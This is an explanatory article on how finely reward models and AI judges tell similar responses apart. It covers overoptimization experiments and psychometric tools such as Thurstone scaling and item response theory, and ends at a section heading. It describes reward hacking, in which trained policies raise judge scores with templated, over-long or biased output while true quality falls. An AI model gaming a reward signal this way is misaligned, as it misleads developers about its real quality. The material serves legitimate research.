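# How finely preference models tell similar responses apart, and whether this explains reward hacking

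## Preference models and what goes wrong when they are optimized

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text. Turning it into an assistant takes further training on some signal of which responses are good. For many requests, such as those for medical advice, explanations or summaries, no program can check the answer, so developers rely on preference models, which indicate which of two responses is better. Some of these are reward models, networks that give each response a numerical score. Others are AI judges, general language models prompted to grade or compare responses. The model trained on the signal is called the policy.

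A preference model is an imperfect proxy for the quality people want. When developers train a policy against it for long enough, the scores often keep rising while the responses get worse. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward without the quality the reward should measure. One possible cause is that the preference model has coarse resolution, meaning it can't reliably detect small differences in quality. Researchers disagree about whether coarse resolution causes the decline or merely accompanies it, and the disagreement depends on details of how developers build these models and use their scores.

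### From labelled pairs to a score

Reward models learn from pairs. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The standard way to turn such marks into scores, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

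P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The formula depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Psychometricians would read this curve as a measure of how well a judge tells responses apart.

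To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, and adjust the weights to make the annotators' choices more probable. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with no reward gap, 0.13 for a pair ranked correctly by a gap of 2, and 2.13 for a pair ranked wrongly by the same gap, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

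Preference labels usually record which response won, but not by how much. Annotators sometimes rate the strength of their preference, but Lambert describes discarding that information as the most common practice. Meta's Llama 2 team added it to the loss as a margin, and the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. Without strength ratings, a large reward gap means that one response should win nearly every time, not that it is much better. A small improvement that every annotator notices can produce a larger gap than a big improvement that half of them overlook.

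An AI judge needs no such training, although some developers do train models specially for the job. Instead, the developer writes instructions. In MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants, the judge is told to compare two answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, disregard their order and length, and choose A, B or a tie. When the judge supplies the reward for training, many developers now give it a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. A rubric of ten equally weighted criteria can produce only eleven different scores, so some of the coarseness comes from the rubric's design.

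### Best-of-n, the KL penalty and GRPO

The simplest way to use a preference model's scores is best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user receives the top one. This selection amounts to a new policy that produces high-scoring responses more often than the original. The usual measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) distance. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original. For best-of-n, the conventional formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 5.9 for 1,000, so the distance grows very slowly as n increases.

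In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring responses more probable. This process can also train the policy to produce text that scores highly for reasons other than quality, so developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the penalty is β log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the current policy gives the token and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting one.

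Most algorithms need some baseline against which to call a score good. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and the update weights response i by its advantage,

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

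If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same advantages, so in a nearly tied group, noise affects the policy as much as large differences in score would. GRPO also keeps a KL penalty, but adds it to the loss instead of the reward.

### The founding experiment

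It had been clear for years that this could go wrong, but nobody had measured it carefully, because true quality meant human opinion, and collecting human opinions at every stage of optimization is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judgments with the score of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters. This score is called the gold reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the response with the higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of these labels for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are called proxy rewards. They then optimized a policy against the proxy reward, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

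The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and the gold reward set to zero for the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how quickly the harm from over-optimization grows.

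With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve gives a gold reward of 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. The reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and zero at d = 10, where the policy is no better than it was at the start. These numbers are only illustrative, since d = 5 is a KL distance of 25, which would take some 200 billion samples per prompt, whereas the largest run in the experiment used 60,000 and ended near d = 3.2. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. It reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

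Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial rather than derivation, and the second cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n form, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies made b smaller, smoothly and predictably. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty had no benefit over stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

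Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its rules of thumb stop working. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They look beyond random noise because noise alone would not make gold reward fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and noise made up half the variance, each extra point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of gold on average. On this account, poor resolution alone makes optimization inefficient, and a preference model must have some other flaw before optimizing it does harm.

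The gold model is a large reward model used in place of human judgment, so the results cannot show where it is wrong about what people want, including any errors it shares with the proxies.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning curve fits the results well. A plain quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well, so the exact formula probably deserves less weight than the overall shape.

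AI judges produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by GRPO on medical and science rubrics, with a cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded responses to a separate set of prompts. On the medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same responses climbed to 72 percent. On the science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in its scores would shift the whole curve without making it decline, though they grant that errors that change along with the policy could cause a decline. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar divergence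 with two different training judges and a panel of three stronger ones. Its training judge often gave credit for a criterion when the response contained none of the required content.

A decline in true reward no longer seems inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that under fairly mild conditions, the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how true reward varies with the proxy score.

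Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy twice on medical prompts, changing only the judge. The weak judge agreed with a panel of frontier models on 83 percent of criteria and the strong one on 92 percent. On HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Whether a good enough judge solves the problem depends on which evaluation is treated as the true measure of quality. Strong judges that graded without a rubric preferred the original model to the trained one, even when the strong judge had been used in training, and they marked the trained model down on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

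The 2022 experiment found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result, but the effect is now clearer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 labelled pairs. The best gold reward attainable grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, which rises by only 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 pairs. In the paper's theory, the ceiling is about √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and a KL distance of K, so the data can support no further gain once K has passed log M. The same trend held when the labels were noisy enough to reverse a third of them. Because the noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, those reversals would have fallen mostly on close pairs. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled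 responses rather than training policies, so it is still unknown whether the rule carries over to reinforcement learning.

### Late reward hacking

Based on these experiments, late reward hacking can be defined as the stage after the gold reward peaks, while the proxy reward is still rising. The number of training steps is a poor guide to when this stage begins. The medical run of Yang and colleagues entered it at about step 240, and the strong-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues did not enter it on HealthBench. The proxy reward doesn't show when it begins either. In each of the four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's reward was highest at or just before the final checkpoint, regardless of how the panel's scores changed.

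The policy's responses also tend to become less varied in this stretch. In Yang and colleagues' ordinary runs, the late responses consisted largely of template, with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science prompts every one of them reached the length limit. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of next token are, averaged 0.295 late in the science run and 0.347 in a run that hid a random part of the rubric at each step. The run with the hidden rubric parts also lost less of its gold reward. Some narrowing is expected because each update moves probability toward whatever scored best in the last batch, which makes two responses drawn from the same policy more alike. If they also become closer in quality, the preference model has to distinguish smaller and smaller differences with no more resolution than it had at the start.

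*DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy, and addresses this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh samples. There are two possible explanations for the problem. The policy's responses may have become unlike any the reward model was trained on, or they may have become so similar to each other as the policy improved that the reward model can no longer rank them. The second explanation is the one that psychometric tools can test.

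## Psychometric measures of how finely a judge can discriminate

The methods for measuring discrimination come from psychophysics, the study of how judgments relate to physical quantities. The field began in nineteenth-century Germany with experiments such as comparing lifted weights. Psychologists later extended its methods to things with no physical measure, such as handwriting and school essays, which are close to what a preference model judges. But the inventors designed these methods for human judges, and reward models differ from humans in ways that change how to interpret the results.

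### The just-noticeable difference

Ernst Weber found that the just-noticeable difference in weight, the smallest increase a person can notice, is a roughly fixed fraction of the weight already in the hand. Someone who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams would need about 20 to notice a change from 1,000 grams.

"Noticeable" is ambiguous, because people don't go abruptly from never noticing a difference to always noticing it. Someone who compares two nearly equal weights many times will pick the heavier one more often than chance, but well short of always. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone removed the ambiguity in *Three Psychophysical Laws* by stating Weber's law as a proportion. Under constant conditions, the ratio between two stimuli that people tell apart correctly in a given share of attempts is constant. The share is arbitrary, but it is usually set at 75 percent,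 which is halfway between guessing and always being right when there are two options.

Gustav Fechner's law is S = K log R, where S is the strength of the sensation, R is the physical magnitude of the stimulus and K is a constant, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Thurstone pointed out that this law and Weber's can hold without each other, though people often conflate them. Weber's law describes how often people confuse two stimuli, while Fechner's describes how far apart the stimuli seem. Fechner's law could therefore be true of a judge who never made a mistake, but Weber's law would not apply to that judge. The same distinction applies to reward models, because a model can give two responses very different rewards and still be wrong about which is better.

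There is little reason to expect Weber's law to hold for text quality, because the law concerns ratios, which require a scale with a true zero, and quality ratings don't have one. A response rated 8 out of 10 is not twice as good as one rated 4. But the just-noticeable difference could still change with the level of quality. A preference model might distinguish a bad medical answer from a mediocre one when their ratings differ by one point, but distinguish two excellent answers only when they differ by three. Much of the argument about late reward hacking depends on whether this happens.

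### Comparing things that have no physical measure

Weights have grams, but handwriting has no such unit. Also in 1927, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to build a scale from comparisons alone. Each time a judge looks at a specimen, it makes some impression of excellence, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next. The impressions of specimen A form a normal distribution around a typical value S(A), with a standard deviation σ(A) that Thurstone named the discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen has a large dispersion. The judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Because the difference between two such impressions is also normal,

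S(A) − S(B) = z √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A) σ(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two impressions and z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of comparisons A wins. If A wins half the time, z is 0 and the specimens have the same scale value. If A wins 75 percent of the time, z is 0.67.

The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, since every pair could have its own correlation, so Thurstone listed a series of simplifications. The simplest, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the dispersions equal. In units of that dispersion, the distance is 1.41z, and a specimen that wins three quarters of its comparisons with a rival lies 0.95 units above it.

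Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one turns Case V into the Bradley-Terry model. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. Training a reward model is therefore a form of Thurstone's scaling in which a neural network computes the scale values, so the network can also score texts that nobody has compared.

A single just-noticeable difference can't describe a judge if the assumption of equal dispersions fails. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, each one and a half times as ambiguous as the one before. B beats A in 71 percent of comparisons and C beats B equally often, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Preference models probably have a similar problem, since they compare one-line factual answers as well as long pieces of advice. A threshold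 averaged over all prompts may fit none of them well.

### The psychometric function

When an experimenter has an independent measure of the difference between two stimuli, the natural thing to do is plot the share of correct verdicts against it. The resulting curve is the psychometric function. In 2001, Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, gave its general form as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x),

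where x is the size of the difference and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the share of correct verdicts when there is nothing to detect, which is 0.5 when the judge must choose between two options. The lapse rate λ is the share of errors that remains however large the difference is, because people blink or press the wrong button. Two further numbers describe F. The threshold is the difference at which F reaches a chosen level, and the slope is how steeply F rises there. With two options, F = 0.5 corresponds to roughly 75 percent correct.

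Leaving out the lapse rate can make the estimated slope much too low. In one of Wichmann and Hill's examples, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials. On the last trial of the easiest block, after answering all the others correctly, the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong, which lowers accuracy in that block from 100 to 98 percent. If the fitted curve has to reach 100 percent, this one error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. Such a curve gives errors on very easy trials almost no probability, so it has to flatten to fit one. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 6 percent, the estimated slope is 1.062, almost unchanged. Wichmann and Hill suggest that an observer whose true lapse rate exceeds 6 percent needs more encouragement and may need to be replaced.

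Preference models also make errors on easy pairs. The test set may contain a wrong label, or the responses may concern a subject the model knows nothing about. An analysis without a lapse rate would treat these errors as evidence that the model can't make fine distinctions.

### Threshold and bias

Suppose a judge's verdicts follow a logistic curve with scale s,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/s)),

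where g is the quality of A minus the quality of B. The probability is 75 percent when exp(−g/s) equals one third, which gives g = s ln 3, or about 1.10s. If s is 2 quality points, the just-noticeable difference is 2.2 points. A response that is 1 point better wins 62 percent of the time, and one that is 5 points better wins 92 percent.

Now suppose the judge also rates the longer response 1 point too high. When the two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 62 percent of the time. The curve keeps its shape but moves sideways by a point. To win 75 percent of the time, the longer response has to be only 1.2 points better, while the shorter one has to be 3.2 points better. The average is still 2.2. The threshold measures how gradually the curve rises and the bias measures where it is centred, so either can change without the other.

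Bias and poor resolution are easy to confuse, because an experimenter can separate them only by recording which response had the favoured feature. For example, a bias towards longer responses looks like poor resolution if the longer response is better in half the pairs and the analysis pools all the pairs. The table shows how much difference this makes for four hypothetical judges, with all gaps measured in quality points.

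| Scale s | Bias | Just-noticeable difference, bias removed | Favoured response's wins at equal quality | Gap at which pooled verdicts are 75 percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 62% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.2 | 95% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 1.0 |

A small bias barely affects the pooled figure, but a bias of 6 points makes a judge look nearly three times as coarse as it is. Making that judge more sensitive to quality gaps would not remove the problem. The judge with s = 0.5 has the same 1-point bias as the judge in the second row but a much lower threshold, and it favours the longer response more consistently because there is less noise to mask the bias. Finer discrimination is therefore not always an improvement when bias is a concern.

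Lapses also distort the pooled figure. With s = 2, no bias and a lapse rate of 4 percent, accuracy reaches 75 percent at 2.4 points instead of 2.2, although the underlying curve F is the same.

### Luce's semiorders

Economic theories of choice usually assume that indifference is transitive, so a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, should also be indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gives a counterexample in which a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups. The first cup has one cube, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet prefers the first cup to the last.

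Luce named this kind of preference a semiorder. In the simplest version, a person prefers A to B only if A's utility exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold. Luce showed that semiorders are essentially equivalent to a theory in which the just noticeable change in utility can vary with the level of utility.

The psychometric function leads to the same pattern. Two responses count as indistinguishable here if neither wins more than 75 percent of the time. For the unbiased judge with s = 2, if three responses are spaced 1.5 points apart, each beats the one below it 68 percent of the time, so neighbours are indistinguishable. But the best beats the worst 82 percent of the time, so the judge can distinguish those two.

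Whether a human judge can tell two items apart depends partly on how many times they compare them, because a noisy judge can in principle detect any difference given enough repetitions. A person who tasted two neighbouring cups thousands of times might well pick the less sweet one slightly more than half the time. With s = 2, a response that is better by a tenth of a point wins 51.2 percent of verdicts, and it would take about 6,400 comparisons to tell that from an even split.

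Luce's example matters for training because optimization also moves in small steps. Each update might lower quality by less than the just-noticeable difference, so a judge who compared only successive versions of the policy would never notice the decline, even after it became obvious in a comparison with the starting policy. Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having strong judges choose between the trained model and the original.

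### Item response theory

Educational testing has a related set of tools. In the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability that a person with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a person and a test question in place of the two responses, where a correct answer counts as a win for the person. As with reward scores, only the difference between the two values affects the probability.

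The two-parameter model adds a slope a, called the item's discrimination, so the probability of a correct answer becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). The textbook chapter *Introduction to IRT* explains that an item with a flat curve does little to separate strong students from weak ones, because both have similar chances of getting it right. A person one unit above an item's difficulty answers correctly 88 percent of the time if a = 2, but only 62 percent if a = 0.5. The slope a corresponds to 1/s in the logistic curve for the hypothetical judge. The lecture notes *The Rasch Model* also set out a three-parameter version, which adds a floor for lucky guesses. This floor corresponds to Wichmann and Hill's guess rate.

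Item response theory can be applied to preference models in two ways. The first treats the judge as the student and each judging task as a test question. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) did this with 17 language models that graded students' science answers, so θ was a model's grading ability and *b* was how hard an answer was to grade. The second treats the judge as the test question and the responses as the students, as in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026). Then θ is the quality of a response, and *a* is how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality, which is much closer to resolution.

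A pair of responses can be hard to judge because the two are nearly equal in quality, or because the worse one contains a plausible error that fools most judges. In the second case the quality gap may be large, so a model that fails on difficult pairs may lack knowledge rather than the ability to detect small differences.

The most useful concept here is probably information, which measures how precisely an item locates a person on the scale. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total. If a = 1 for every item, a hundred items whose difficulty matches a person's ability provide 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.2. If the items are all 3 units too easy, the person gets 95 percent of them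 right, the total falls to 4.5, and the standard error rises to 0.47. Matching the precision of the original hundred would take about 550 of these easy items. Comparisons are also more informative when they are close. Under Thurstone's weighting, a pair that splits 55 to 45 counts nearly nine times as much in determining the scale as a pair that splits 99 to 1.

A judge's precision can therefore vary widely along the quality scale. Suppose a judge has a discrimination parameter of a = 2 and gives the top grade half the time to responses of quality 1. The chance of a top grade rises from 27 to 50 percent between quality 0.5 and quality 1, but only from 95 to 98 percent between 2.5 and 3. This judge separates ordinary responses well but is almost useless for ranking the best ones. If preference models behave like this, their average accuracy will be a poor guide to their precision in the high-reward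 region, the small share of top-scoring responses that optimization moves the policy toward.

### The quality gap must come from outside the model

A researcher drawing a psychometric function must choose a quantity for the horizontal axis. The reward gap is the most convenient choice because every reward model supplies it, but it makes the measurement circular. If a reward model's probabilities match the annotators' choices perfectly, a plot of its agreement with them against its reward gap will cross 75 percent at a gap of 1.10, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the unit of reward. The crossing point is the same for a model that detects tiny improvements and for one that detects only gross errors, although the less capable model produces smaller reward gaps.

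Thurstone's method has the same limitation. Weber's law refers to physical magnitudes, so a verdict can be correct or incorrect, but Thurstone's law of comparative judgment uses only proportions that, he wrote, "are merely proportions of similar judgments". He later described the law's unit as "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, while noting that it still allows checks of internal consistency. A judge who cared only about length would pass those checks, and the resulting scale would measure length.

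Item response models estimate quality as a hidden variable, but this doesn't guarantee that the variable they estimate is quality. Choi and colleagues infer each response's quality from a judge's own ratings under slightly different prompts, and use the result to check whether the judge is consistent. They test agreement with people separately, using human ratings. A judge with a strong and stable bias could do well on the consistency check while measuring something other than quality.

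An outside measure of response quality might come from questions with checkable answers, from averaging many expert ratings, or from adding a known number of errors to a good response. None of these is ideal. For instance, the number of added errors is known exactly, but five errors are not necessarily five times as bad as one.

Noise in the outside measure of quality also makes the judge seem less discriminating. Suppose the judge's impression of a quality gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, which implies a just-noticeable difference of 2.0. If the true gaps scatter normally around the measured ones with a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the estimated just-noticeable difference rises to 3.4. Anyone fitting such curves to real reward models therefore needs to know how noisy the outside measure is before concluding that the model is coarse.

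### A reward model repeats its mistakes

Thurstone stated that the just-noticeable difference exists only because judges give different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. A scalar reward model gives a text the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical variations, so its chance of choosing the better response in any particular pair is either 0 or 1. In item response theory, this corresponds to an infinite slope, which turns the response curve into a step. Voteview's *The One Parameter logistic model (the Rasch model)* identifies this limit with what psychologists call a Guttman scale.

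Pooling many pairs at each quality gap produces a smooth curve again, but its meaning is different. A threshold of 2.2 points now means that, among pairs 2.2 points apart, the model always ranks three quarters correctly and always ranks the rest wrongly. If a human judge's errors were independent, taking the majority of nine verdicts on such a pair would raise accuracy from 75 to 95 percent. The reward model gives the same verdict on a pair every time, so a majority vote leaves its accuracy at 75 percent.

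Independent random errors in a reward model push the policy in different directions on different occasions and tend to cancel. But if the model overrates some phrase, it will do so whenever the phrase appears, and training can teach the policy to use it. How much the policy can learn from the errors depends on whether they share a pattern, which the psychometric function doesn't measure. Two reward models could have identical psychometric functions, and so the same measured resolution, even if one makes errors scattered over unrelated pairs and the other makes them mainly where the worse response is longer. Optimizing against the second would probably produce much longer responses.

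Thurstone extended his method from one observer judging a pair many times to a group of observers judging it once each. He thought it still worked provided the group was not split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". Similarly, a curve pooled over many response pairs describes a reward model fairly only if no recognizable subset of pairs behaves very differently. The curve also applies only to the kind of responses in the test. Optimization changes the policy's responses, so a curve measured at the start of training may not hold late in the run.

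AI judges fall somewhere between people and reward models. The same judge may give different verdicts when sampled several times, and some variation can remain even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, cite a report that identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo at this setting returned varying probabilities. They warn that querying one fixed model repeatedly may reduce noise but does not create new independent respondents. Ten verdicts from one AI judge still share that judge's biases. Cong and colleagues ran their graders at temperature zero, so their accuracy curves, like those of a reward model, describe a population of answers rather than repeated judgments of the same answer.

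### Undetectable differences still produce a ranking

Thurstone's method doesn't let the judge call two specimens equal. This does little harm with a human judge, who will pick each of two indistinguishable specimens about half the time over many trials. The even split shows that the judge can't tell them apart. A reward model makes the same choice every time for a given pair. Its scores usually have several decimal places, so two different responses almost never tie. It would put all 401 of Luce's cups in a strict order, even if its scores were unrelated to sweetness over such small steps.

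A small reward gap might serve as a warning that two responses are nearly tied. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.02 means the higher-scoring response is preferred with a probability of only 50.5 percent. But best-of-n sampling takes the top response however narrow its lead, and GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so neither method uses this warning. Two equally good responses might also score a full point apart if the model responds to differences in their length, formatting and tone.

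Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by scoring pairs that an outside measure rates as equal. Suppose the reward gaps in such pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each extra point of quality adds 0.5 to the reward on average. The irrelevant variation then has a standard deviation equivalent to 3 points of quality, and if it is normally distributed, the just-noticeable difference is about 2.0 points. This is Thurstone's calculation, applied to variation between texts instead of variation between occasions. It also gives resolution in units of quality, which the reward gap alone doesn't provide.

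AI judges can return ties if their instructions allow it, and rubric scores often tie because few values are possible. A tie gives the policy nothing to learn from, but it doesn't push the policy in an arbitrary direction, as a reward model does when it ranks equally good responses. If a reward model's scores for 16 equally good responses are normally distributed, the highest will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling raises the proxy reward without improving quality.

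## Reward model accuracy on close pairs

Meta collected a large set of response pairs in 2023 while building its Llama 2 chat models, and annotators graded how much better one response was than the other. Meta's reward models became steadily less accurate as the responses became more alike. Later benchmarks judged responses by known errors instead of annotators' opinions, which makes the verdicts easier to check but also changes what counts as a close pair.

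### Accuracy by preference grade in Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and chose one. They also graded the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on pairs held out from training. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on the helpfulness pairs, with each accuracy p also converted to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).

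| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model | Logit | Safety model | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 64.6% | 0.60 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 53.8% | 0.15 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 52.2% | 0.09 |

If a judge's verdicts follow a logistic curve with scale s, the logit of its accuracy equals the quality gap divided by s. An accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to a logit of 1.10, about halfway between the helpfulness model's logits for "better" and "significantly better". When an annotator called a response simply "better", the gap was therefore usually too small for the model to detect reliably.

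This threshold can't be converted into quality points, because the grades are ranked without defined distances between them. Coding the grades as 1, 2, 3 and 4 puts the threshold at about 3.5, while coding them as 1, 2, 4 and 8 puts it at about 6, and nothing in the data favours either choice. The logits suggest that "significantly better" pairs are about twice as far apart as "better" ones, but using logits to measure the distance is circular, as using reward gaps would be.

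Comparing two models on the same pairs avoids this problem. The helpfulness model's logits are between 2.1 and 2.9 times the safety model's, so the safety model needed a gap more than twice as large to reach the same accuracy. Yet the safety model was more discerning on the safety pairs, where its accuracy was 94.3, 76.3, 65.7 and 55.3 percent from the top grade to the bottom, a steeper curve than the helpfulness model's on either set. It did badly on the helpfulness pairs at least partly because it was tracking a different quality. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs alone would not distinguish this from coarse resolution.

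Meta used these grades to add a margin to the training loss. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy mainly on pairs that were easier to separate, so it did little to help the model tell similar responses apart. Touvron and colleagues consider the easier pairs the most important for improving the policy.

### The ceiling set by the labels

Annotators also agree with each other less on similar responses, as Touvron and colleagues note without giving figures. This puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose a label identifies the better response with probability h, the model identifies it with probability m, and their errors are independent. The model then agrees with the label with probability

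hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

A perfect model would score only h, the share of labels that are correct. This matters most for the closest pairs, where the helpfulness model scored 54.7 percent. If 55 percent of those labels were correct, the model was right 97 percent of the time. If 60 percent were correct, it was right 74 percent of the time, and if 70 percent were correct, 62 percent of the time. A score of 54.7 percent could therefore come from a nearly perfect model or a mediocre one.

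Labeling errors are a less plausible explanation for the model's score at the top grade, where annotators called their choice significantly better. A perfect model would score 80.7 percent there only if annotators had picked the worse response in nearly a fifth of the pairs. If they were right 95 percent of the time, the model was right 84 percent of the time. The model probably made a fair number of errors itself, even on clearly different responses.

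These calculations assume that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, which is doubtful because the model learned from annotators like those who labelled the test. If the model and the annotators both overrate long responses, their shared mistakes are counted as correct, and the model appears more accurate than it is. For many requests, there may also be no single better response because people's preferences differ.

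Collecting more labels for each close pair would help, but one extra label wouldn't be enough. If two annotators are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, they agree on only 52 percent of pairs, barely more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A majority vote of 25 such annotators would be right about 85 percent of the time.

Speech researchers use *mean opinion score* tests, which average several listeners' ratings of each recording. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorted pairs of recordings by the difference in their mean scores, divided them into equal groups and counted each reward model's errors. Even the best model that outputs a single score ranked at least 40 percent of the closest pairs wrongly, and errors fell markedly as the difference widened. Llama 2 showed the same pattern, but here the gap is measured numerically. Averaging reduces the noise in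 the labels but doesn't remove it, so some of the errors on the closest pairs probably still come from the listeners' ratings.

### RM-Bench and subtle errors

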